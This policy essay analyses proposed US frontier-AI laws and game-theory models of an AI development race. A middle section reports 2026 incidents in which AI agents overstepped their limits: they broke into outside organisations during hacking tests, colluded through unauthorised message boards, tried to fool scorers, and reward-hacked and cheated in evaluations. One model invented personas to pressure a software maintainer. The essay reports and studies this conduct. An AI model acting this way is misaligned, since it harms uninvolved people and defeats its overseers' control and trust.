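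In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used existing export law against an Anthropic model. Export law controls which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, so it can restrict access to a model, but it is badly suited to stopping an American company from training its next model in the United States. The action also applied only to Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A later law could authorise other restrictions on that ground only if it referred expressly to the Act's emergency-order section. The Commerce Department could presumably still use export law for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a hostile state.

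Disclosure laws require developers to tell the public or the government about risks, but don't limit how fast they develop AI. The best-known American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely shared their definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The draft later became the FRONTIER Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

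Outside its emergency power, the FRONTIER Act mostly requires disclosure and auditing, and a company could comply with these requirements and still develop AI faster. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model they deploy. Those with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. For companies above $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, a licensed outside body would judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

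The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets of that clause. The clause conflicts with Amodei's preference for a federal minimum.

The White House accord that Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed is weaker still, because a company can ignore it without breaking any law. In June, Trump set up a process by executive order for developers to share models with the government before release, but it is also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

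Two other U.S. Senate proposals are harder to classify. S. 2938 would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would bind everyone, but a company that complied could continue its research at full speed. Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. That would slow the growth of computing power for everyone, including customers unconnected to frontier AI, but developers could keep training on the chips they already had.

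### Eight premises for a general law

The case for a law that slows every developer rests on eight premises. Someone who rejects one of them may still want an AI law, but probably a different one.

1. *The danger is common to frontier development.* If it came from one careless company or one badly trained model, the government could stop that company or model and leave the others alone.

2. *Firms acting alone hold back too little.* Zuckerberg denies this when he argues that each lab has the incentive and the ability to go at a safe pace.

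3. *Private agreements do not cure this.* Developers might promise one another to slow down, though antitrust law limits what competitors can agree. If such promises were lawful and held, Congress would have less reason to step in.

4. *Others bear the harm.* A company that risked only its investors' money could decide for itself how much to risk. The case for compulsion is stronger when the victims neither chose the activity nor profit from it.

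5. *The time gained is worth its cost.* A delay also postpones medicines and other benefits. The extra months therefore have to buy something, such as better safeguards or a clearer view of the danger.

6. *Restraint would not backfire.* A law could make matters worse if it moved the work to less careful developers or to countries outside its reach.

7. *A public authority can establish the risk well enough to bind those who disagree.* Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree, and a law can't simply adopt one man's judgement and fine the other for not sharing it.

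8. *No narrower lawful measure would do.* Individual orders, mandatory testing and disclosure all interfere less with developers who have done nothing wrong. Supporters of a general rule have to show why these would fail, and the rule itself must respect constitutional limits.

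## Whether the danger belongs to one firm or to all frontier development

A finding that one model is dangerous supports a law slowing every developer only if other developers' models are dangerous for the same reason. If a restaurant's cook left the chicken out overnight, closing that kitchen protects its customers. But if the chicken arrived spoiled from a supplier that serves forty other restaurants, closing one kitchen doesn't protect customers at the others.

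Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks this kind of distinction is "irrelevant" to whether AI's safety problems have become real. He argues that the hacks of summer 2026 made them real, whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or industry-wide negligence. He is right about that, though the cause matters a great deal to anyone drafting a law. Better precautions would fix negligence, but they would only contain a technology that nobody can control.

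### What the models did

The most serious case is still the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part anyway. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's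 systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. These were far too long to read by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Nearly all the other agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A legislator would most want to know whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it, but the agreed scope excluded both questions.

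OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, run by the contractor Irregular, had an open connection. For much of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

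The models behaved differently once the evidence suggested that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly rejected it, and its malicious software ran on 15 real machines. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet. The misbehaviour rate could be much higher among runs that had a working connection and a task that gave the model reason to use it. Anthropic didn't say how many such runs there were.

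Meta's case followed within days. Its model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, altered the internal environment of a publicly unidentified company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reported that Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular, a testing contractor. An OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during testing by Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The total number of such cases is unknown, and Irregular published its findings without giving one, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

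The closest thing to a comparison between developers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' hacking filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

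Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. These counts don't support a ranking of the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could have produced several others. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

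In the autumn, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and that the company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The Russian-language outlet The Insider, in *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, added that OpenAI had reported unexpected activity by its own agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Nobody had asked for any of these actions, but they were much less serious than breaking into a company.

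### Carelessness at particular firms

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face attack before it began. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal software store. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

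Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the breach, and OpenAI has conceded that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. If those failures were the whole explanation, the right remedy would be an order against OpenAI, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is designed to allow, and Meta and Google would have done nothing to deserve a restriction.

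But the other organisations weren't much more careful. Some of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April, and it found them in late July only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. It has since acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests live could have exposed the problem sooner. AISI, a government body with no product to sell, made a similar mistake. It had long judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An order against one of these organisations would leave most of the problem in place, because experienced testers under quite different pressures all made the same kind of error.

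### Faults in how everyone ran the tests

In all of these hacking tests, the testers removed safeguards to measure a model's full ability, asked it to attack something, and relied on a barrier or an instruction that failed. Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made success within the rules seem impossible to the agent.

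A model with an impossible task, plenty of time and a way out seems much more likely to misbehave than one with ordinary work to do. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised its surroundings during ExploitGym and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. METR's tests also provide some evidence that such incidents are avoidable. METR (2026) reported that a first scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, though METR had not yet finished looking.

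The Irregular cases are closer to one fault than to three, and they don't prove an industry-wide problem, because all three developers hired the same contractor, whose test environment had an open connection. At the end of July the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". More disclosures followed, but Irregular called Meta's the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had reported.

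The remedy for faulty tests is a rule on testing, which could require sealed networks, live monitoring, a check that each task can be solved, and the same standards for contractors as for developers. The rule would bind every developer but would not limit how capable their models become. It might delay a release by some weeks while a company rebuilt its test systems. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If that is right, a testing rule would address most of them.

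It would not deal with all of them. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still broke the rules. At OpenAI, the behaviour began in ordinary training, well before the July test. The earliest known example came from an agent that no one had asked to hack anything. Its job was to complete a spreadsheet, and when it could not open some linked files, it tried to break through a restriction to get them.

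### Habits that models acquire in training

In reinforcement learning, the scorer usually checks the result of an attempt and may not detect how the model got it. If the model cheats undetected, training strengthens the cheating. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

OpenAI found this in the training of the models behind the attack. It had told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the scorer rewarded it. In another task, an agent gave itself control of the computer to change the time shown on a post, and also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that both cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common during training.

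Every leading developer uses reinforcement learning, so a fault in the method could appear in all their models. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in "all current frontier LLMs" (large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots and agents), though it has an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Amodei agrees that the attack was not one company's failure, and argues that every developer should act as if it had happened to them. He has less reason to excuse OpenAI, a direct competitor, but he wants regulation that covers both companies.

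The best independent evidence comes from tests that AISI published a week before it discovered its own incident. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules and looked for attempts to cheat, running 475 tests per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of them. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic monitor can miss cases. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has also found cheating in its tests of agents.

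Still, AISI's definition of cheating includes searching the web for an answer, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. The study also covered only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It supports the claim that both developers' models tend to break rules, and makes it likely that other developers' models do too, but it doesn't show how many models would go as far as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

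AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that more capable models did not cheat more often, which complicates the case for a general slowdown. AISI inferred that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, including its alignment training. If so, a company that trains more carefully can get a better-behaved model at the same level of capability, but a law that slowed all developers equally would not reward that care. A legislator might do better to set a maximum rate of serious rule-breaking and slow only the developers that exceed it.

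A model's behavior depends on its setting as well as its training. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in only one of 35 runs at AISI, but dozens of copies of it joined the message board at OpenAI. A test that gave each company a single score would not show this difference.

A shared tendency does not by itself justify slowing every developer. Supporters of a slowdown also have to show that the tendency grows more dangerous as models improve, and that developers can't train it away in time. The first claim is plausible, because a model that cheats in one run out of ten is a much more serious threat if it can break into a bank than if it can barely program. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators should treat this as a worry rather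 than a calculation, as Amodei does.

There is little evidence either way on whether developers can fix the problem in time. Researchers reported this kind of cheating more than a year earlier and it persists, which led AISI to warn that training it away may not be easy. But of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it identified its target as real. That was a single run, and the model had already scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic conceded that the model should have stopped sooner.

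### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's case for slowing down rests on two dangers. Agents misbehave, and AI now helps to build its successors, which he says is starting to happen across the industry. Any company with a model that is good at research can use it to help build the next one, so the second danger doesn't depend on a badly run test.

The published figures measure different things. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes measures output, not the speed of research. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times as fast. The project then takes 68% as long as before, so research goes about one and a half times as fast. The other 60% of the original time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for chips and working out what the results mean, so even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times as fast.

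METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is more useful, because it concerns the models the research produced. But it covers only one company and only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train a model to do. Progress at choosing good research questions may be slower.

The estimate also doesn't show whether the gains will compound. If the first generation of models takes six months to build and each generation makes work on the next 20% faster, the second takes five months, the third a little over four, and the eleventh about one. All eleven would arrive in less than three years. But if the first gain is 20% and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the time per generation levels off at about four months, and there is no explosion. The early generations look similar in both cases, and METR compared only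 one year with the year before, which is too little to distinguish them.

Here too the remedy depends on the cause. If Anthropic were far ahead in automating its research, an official could order it to wait without restricting other developers. If the problem were that outsiders can't see what companies do with unreleased models, a duty to report internal use would be enough for now. But if any sufficiently good model speeds up its developer's work, an order against the leader would have to be repeated for each company that caught up, and a general rule would make more sense.

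This last possibility seems the most likely, because nothing in the mechanism is specific to Anthropic. The July letter offers some support, since employees of several developers used it to warn about automated AI research. But the letter is evidence of what insiders expect, and the strongest measurement comes from one firm. Faster research also isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous when safety work, which AI can speed up too, fails to keep pace. The natural target for a law is therefore the use of new models to build their successors, as in Amodei's proposed waiting period. A ban on all large training runs would restrict far more than this danger requires.

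### How common the danger is, and what would settle it

The evidence from 2026 shows that OpenAI was not the only one at fault. It makes a good case for a general rule on testing, because at least three developers and a government institute ran or commissioned tests that let models act against outsiders. The case for a general slowdown is weaker. Frontier models probably share a tendency to cheat, but its most dangerous form appeared when safeguards were off and many tasks were impossible, and some companies may train their models differently enough to avoid it.

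An experiment could provide strong evidence on whether the danger is specific to one firm or common to all frontier developers. An independent tester would put the leading models from every developer in the same sealed environment, with a fake route to the outside and fake victims. Half the tasks would be solvable and half impossible, and the instructions would state exactly what was off limits. The tester would run each model many times, wiping the environment between runs so that no agent could leave anything for the next, and would then repeat the experiment with the normal safeguards on.

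If one developer's models attacked the fake victims and the others almost never did, the fault would lie mainly in that developer's training, and an order against that developer would be the better tool. If hardly any model attacked them when the task was solvable and the limits were clear, a rule on testing would probably be enough. But if models from every developer kept attacking under those conditions, the danger would be shared across developers, and the case for a general restriction would be much stronger. However, a model may recognise the fake victims as fake. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, so a model's written reasoning would need careful reading either way.

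A tendency shared by several developers' models might still have a quick fix, so investigators also need to examine how the models were trained. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause, The Decoder reported. If OpenAI retrained a model without rewarding any cheating and the model then kept to the rules in new situations, other developers could be required to do the same, and a long slowdown would achieve little. If the cheating returned in the next, more capable model, or merely became harder to detect, developers would need more time.

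Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR's most useful finding would be why Opus 4.7 kept going after concluding that its target was real. If Anthropic's training rewarded similar behaviour, as OpenAI's did, two competing companies would have produced the same fault independently.

For self-improvement, the key measurement is METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, repeated every few months and extended to OpenAI, Google and Meta. If all four companies accelerated similarly, and the gains did not shrink from one generation to the next, that would be strong evidence of a common danger. If the gains shrank, or only one company had them, Congress would have less reason to slow the rest.

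## Whether competition stops firms from holding back alone

No law is needed if each developer slows down on its own, even if all their models pose the same danger. Zuckerberg expects them to, while the signers of the July letter think competition prevents it. A small game with invented numbers shows what each side has to assume.

### Two firms that can wait or proceed

Two AI firms have each built a powerful but risky model. Each can wait until the model is safer or proceed now. They compete for a market worth 100, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one proceeds, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both wait, 6% if one proceeds and 10% if both do.

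L is what each firm would lose in a catastrophe, not counting losses to everyone else, and is measured in the same units as the market. A firm's payoff is its share of the market minus the chance of catastrophe times L. The table gives this payoff in general and for L = 100.

| | Rival waits | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 50 − 0.01L = 49 | 20 − 0.06L = 14 |
| Firm proceeds | 80 − 0.06L = 74 | 50 − 0.10L = 40 |

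At L = 100, each firm does better by proceeding whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 49 if the rival waits, and 40 instead of 14 if the rival proceeds. Both firms therefore proceed and get 40 each, though they would have had 49 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI labs' position. Neither firm is reckless, and both already know that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so warning them again would change nothing.

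Waiting becomes the better choice if L is large enough. If the rival waits, a firm that proceeds gains 30 in market share but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.05L. Waiting is better when that loss exceeds 30, meaning L is above 600. If the rival proceeds, the firm still gains 30 by proceeding too, but it adds only 4 points of risk, so waiting is better only when L is above 750.

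Above 750, each firm waits whatever the other does, so no law is needed. Between 600 and 750, each firm wants to wait only if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. Fortune (2026) published an argument that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

How sure a firm must be that its rival will wait depends on where L falls in that range. At L = 700, the firm should wait if it thinks the chance of its rival waiting is above 29%. At L = 620, it needs to be 84% sure. Inspectors who could show each firm that the other had stopped might therefore be enough to get both to wait, without any penalty.

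When L is below 600, inspection alone is not enough to make both firms wait, because a firm that knows its rival is waiting can gain the most by proceeding. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine. At L = 100, any fine above 26 for proceeding would make both firms wait.

The cut-offs depend on the numbers chosen, since each is the market share a firm gains by proceeding divided by the risk it adds. If proceeding alone won 60% of the market instead of 80%, the cut-offs would fall from 600 and 750 to 200 and 250. The two sides can therefore disagree about how much business a firm loses by delaying and how much safer the world gets when one firm stops, as well as about L.

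### Zuckerberg's claim as a claim about L

Zuckerberg wrote that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to make their models more aligned (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*). In the game, his claim means that L is large, because a careless lab would lose its customers and have to pay for the damage. A law would be unnecessary only if L were above 750, fifteen times the 50 that each firm earns when they act alike. A firm whose only asset is its share of this market would go bankrupt long before it lost that much. Its executives may value their own lives and reputations far more highly than that, but the companies' behaviour would have to show it.

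Zuckerberg's argument is stronger if customers react before any catastrophe. If they distrusted the firm that proceeded, it might win only 55 of the market and leave 45 for its careful rival. The cut-offs would then drop to 100 and 125, and ordinary liability could provide the remaining deterrent. Such a reaction is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions, but much less plausible for faults that appear inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so customers could punish OpenAI only by giving up its other products.

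Some evidence also suggests that a higher personal risk changes behaviour less than the game predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers raced each other over at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

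Players facing a maximum of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and apparently also when they were falling behind. These last two patterns are weaker evidence because they come from analyses done only after the planned comparisons had found nothing. Volunteers in a short game also have no boards or lawyers to restrain them. But if executives behave similarly, raising L will help less than Zuckerberg expects, especially at a company that is falling behind.

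### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

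Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters. When it is high, the most capable team usually wins even if others cut corners, and when it is low, cutting corners can decide the race.

Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n. Setting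 the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Each team then expects to win less often, so it is harmed less often by its own carelessness, but it gains just as much from cutting corners. Enmity increases that gain, because a team that hates to lose will risk more to win. If the two teams were half as hostile, both would choose complete safety.

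A more surprising result is that information about capability can make disaster more likely. When every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety at only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Many contests are close, which leaves the leader almost no room for precautions. For two fully hostile teams with µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when neither team knows any capability, including its own, to 67% when both know both. It is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions for a better chance of winning.

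Adding teams makes the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats a large field. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team chooses once and that the race has a single winner, but real developers keep releasing models and can change course when a rival does.

### Models of the race since 2025

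Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that a race with more firms is more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. As the number of firms grows, each puts more of its resources into speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

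*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) makes a related argument about the United States and China. Uncertainty normally makes an investor wait, but waiting loses its value when a rival's failure would ruin the investor too. The same effect explains why the cut-off in the two-firm game rises from 600 to 750 once the rival has proceeded.

In some of these models, restraint by one firm can still be useful. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to work out how much they would slow down. He modelled three labs as they progress from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning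 a commercial prize.

When all three labs spend half their compute on research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk drops to 57%. The same cut imposed on every lab lowers the risk to 6%. One lab's cut therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up in response to a modest slowdown if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway.

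These figures aren't evidence about whether real labs race, because Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research and then set the reward for speed to produce that result. The 75% risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan repeated the main calculations at 25%, labs still raced much faster than a common rule would allow, but the rule removed 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Below roughly 12%, the calibration fails because no reward for speed produces the assumed race, but this doesn't mean labs would stop racing. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though they don't assume full-speed development. The model's headline numbers therefore depend on an unusually high estimate of the danger.

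Gan's model is also a reason to doubt that audits would slow the race. If every lab had to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by doing more research. The same share would lower the risk to about 4% under a common rule on speed.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest to the two-firm game. Its two firms care only about profit and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high enough, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. If it is in between,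 either can happen. These three cases correspond to the ranges below 600, above 750 and between the two, respectively.

Each firm can hold the other back by keeping to the safe pace as long as its rival does and threatening to race if its rival breaks away. The conclusion about the range below 600 is therefore limited, because it assumes the two-firm game is played only once. If the same firms played it repeatedly at L = 100, the threat to proceed in every later round once the other had proceeded could keep both waiting, provided each valued the next round at least 74% as much as the current one. The threat doesn't work if a firm can win a decisive lead before its rival notices.

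Fudenberg and Koh examined what happens when firms hide their newest models until release. When the risk is in the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors in Amodei's first proposal, would shorten that delay. When the risk is low, firms can't sustain a safe pace even if the delay is very short.

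This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous. But the teams in that model choose once and can't respond to what they learn, whereas here a firm that speeds up in secret risks starting a race when its rival finds out. The AI industry is closer to the second case, so disclosure probably helps more than it hurts. Disclosure would be safer still if evaluators reported whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but not exactly how capable its best model was.

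An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop. Each firm would rather stop second, even when it can observe the other well. If the firms doubt each other's rationality enough, they race until disaster strikes. A way for both to stop at the same moment could therefore be as useful as inspection.

### What firms' restraint in 2026 shows

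OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all held back in 2026, so competition does not prevent all restraint. Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. No firm holds back in the game at L = 100, so the game does not describe the industry completely.

These events fit well with a weaker version of the premise, in which competition deters a firm from a long wait but not from a short one. Suppose a firm finds a security hole that takes two weeks to fix. The firm loses 1 point of the market by delaying but removes 2 percentage points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile for any L above 50. In the game's longer wait, it would give up 30 points of the market to remove only 4 or 5 percentage points of risk. A firm with an L of 100 would therefore fix the hole and resume work without the longer wait. OpenAI did something similar when it closed known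 flaws and resumed training within days or weeks.

An attack may also raise L for a time, since a second attack soon afterwards would anger customers and regulators more. If so, companies should become less willing to pause as memories of the first attack fade, but it is too early to tell.

Firms that have held back for longer were ahead of their rivals or kept their research going. Anthropic was ahead when it held back Mythos, and it could still use the model itself. The pausing policy Anthropic adopted in February is the best documentary evidence for the premise that competition stops firms from holding back alone, because a company known for caution made its restraint depend on its rivals' position.

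No leading developer is known to have stopped its frontier research for a year, or to have let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety. Zuckerberg could reply that nobody needed to, since a longer pause would have been pointless if two weeks was enough to fix the problem. The public record can't settle this, because a short pause looks much the same from outside whether the company had no need for a longer one or feared its rivals. Internal documents could reveal the reason if they showed that a company decided it needed six more months but took only two because a competitor was about to launch.

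In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, describes how that might happen. One company spends six months on safety testing, while a rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers and cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores says that labs are already shortening their evaluations. He was arguing for his own bill, and shorter tests may be partly due to better tools, but his account matches the experiment in which players took more risks after their opponents did.

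The game also explains why executives might ask for limits while continuing to race. At L = 100, a firm does best by proceeding until a law binds both firms, and it would welcome that law because its payoff would rise from 40 to 49. Bueno de Mesquita likewise argues that calls for AI regulation needn't come from public spirit. A firm in that position should at least support an effective rule when a legislature offers one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Bores's complaint that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI may have had good objections to those bills, and requiring audits is different from limiting the speed of development. Still, its lobbying is a reason to give its general statements less weight.

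The evidence supports a limited version of the premise that competition stops firms from holding back alone. Firms will pause briefly to fix a known fault, and a firm in the lead can pause somewhat longer. Stopping frontier research for several months while an equal rival continues would be a far greater sacrifice than any developer has yet made alone.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A developer publishes its safety methods, which others can copy, and its responsible practices attract talented staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Amodei stresses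 that "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

In the game, good recruits and loyal customers would let the careful firm keep more of the market. If it kept 45 instead of 20 when its rival proceeded alone, the cut-offs would fall to 100 and 125, as they do when customers distrust a careless firm. Amodei's argument is therefore very similar to Zuckerberg's, but Amodei also thinks the opposite pressure is real and wants a law.

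The main objection is that a safety-minded company adds another fast competitor. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that his approach works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Race models suggest the problem could be serious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a strong new team usually makes everyone take less care, and it can also shrink the leader's margin when capabilities are public. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues likewise found that an additional firm pushes the others toward speed. Anthropic's existence has made the world safer only if its influence on other companies' safety outweighs how much it sped up the race.

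Amodei believes that Anthropic's example influences its rivals, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. His best evidence is his own account of recruitment, and rivals may become interested in a practice without adopting it. Embedded evaluators are a more promising example because Anthropic committed to them first and the White House accord then recommended similar steps for other developers, though rivals may not follow through.

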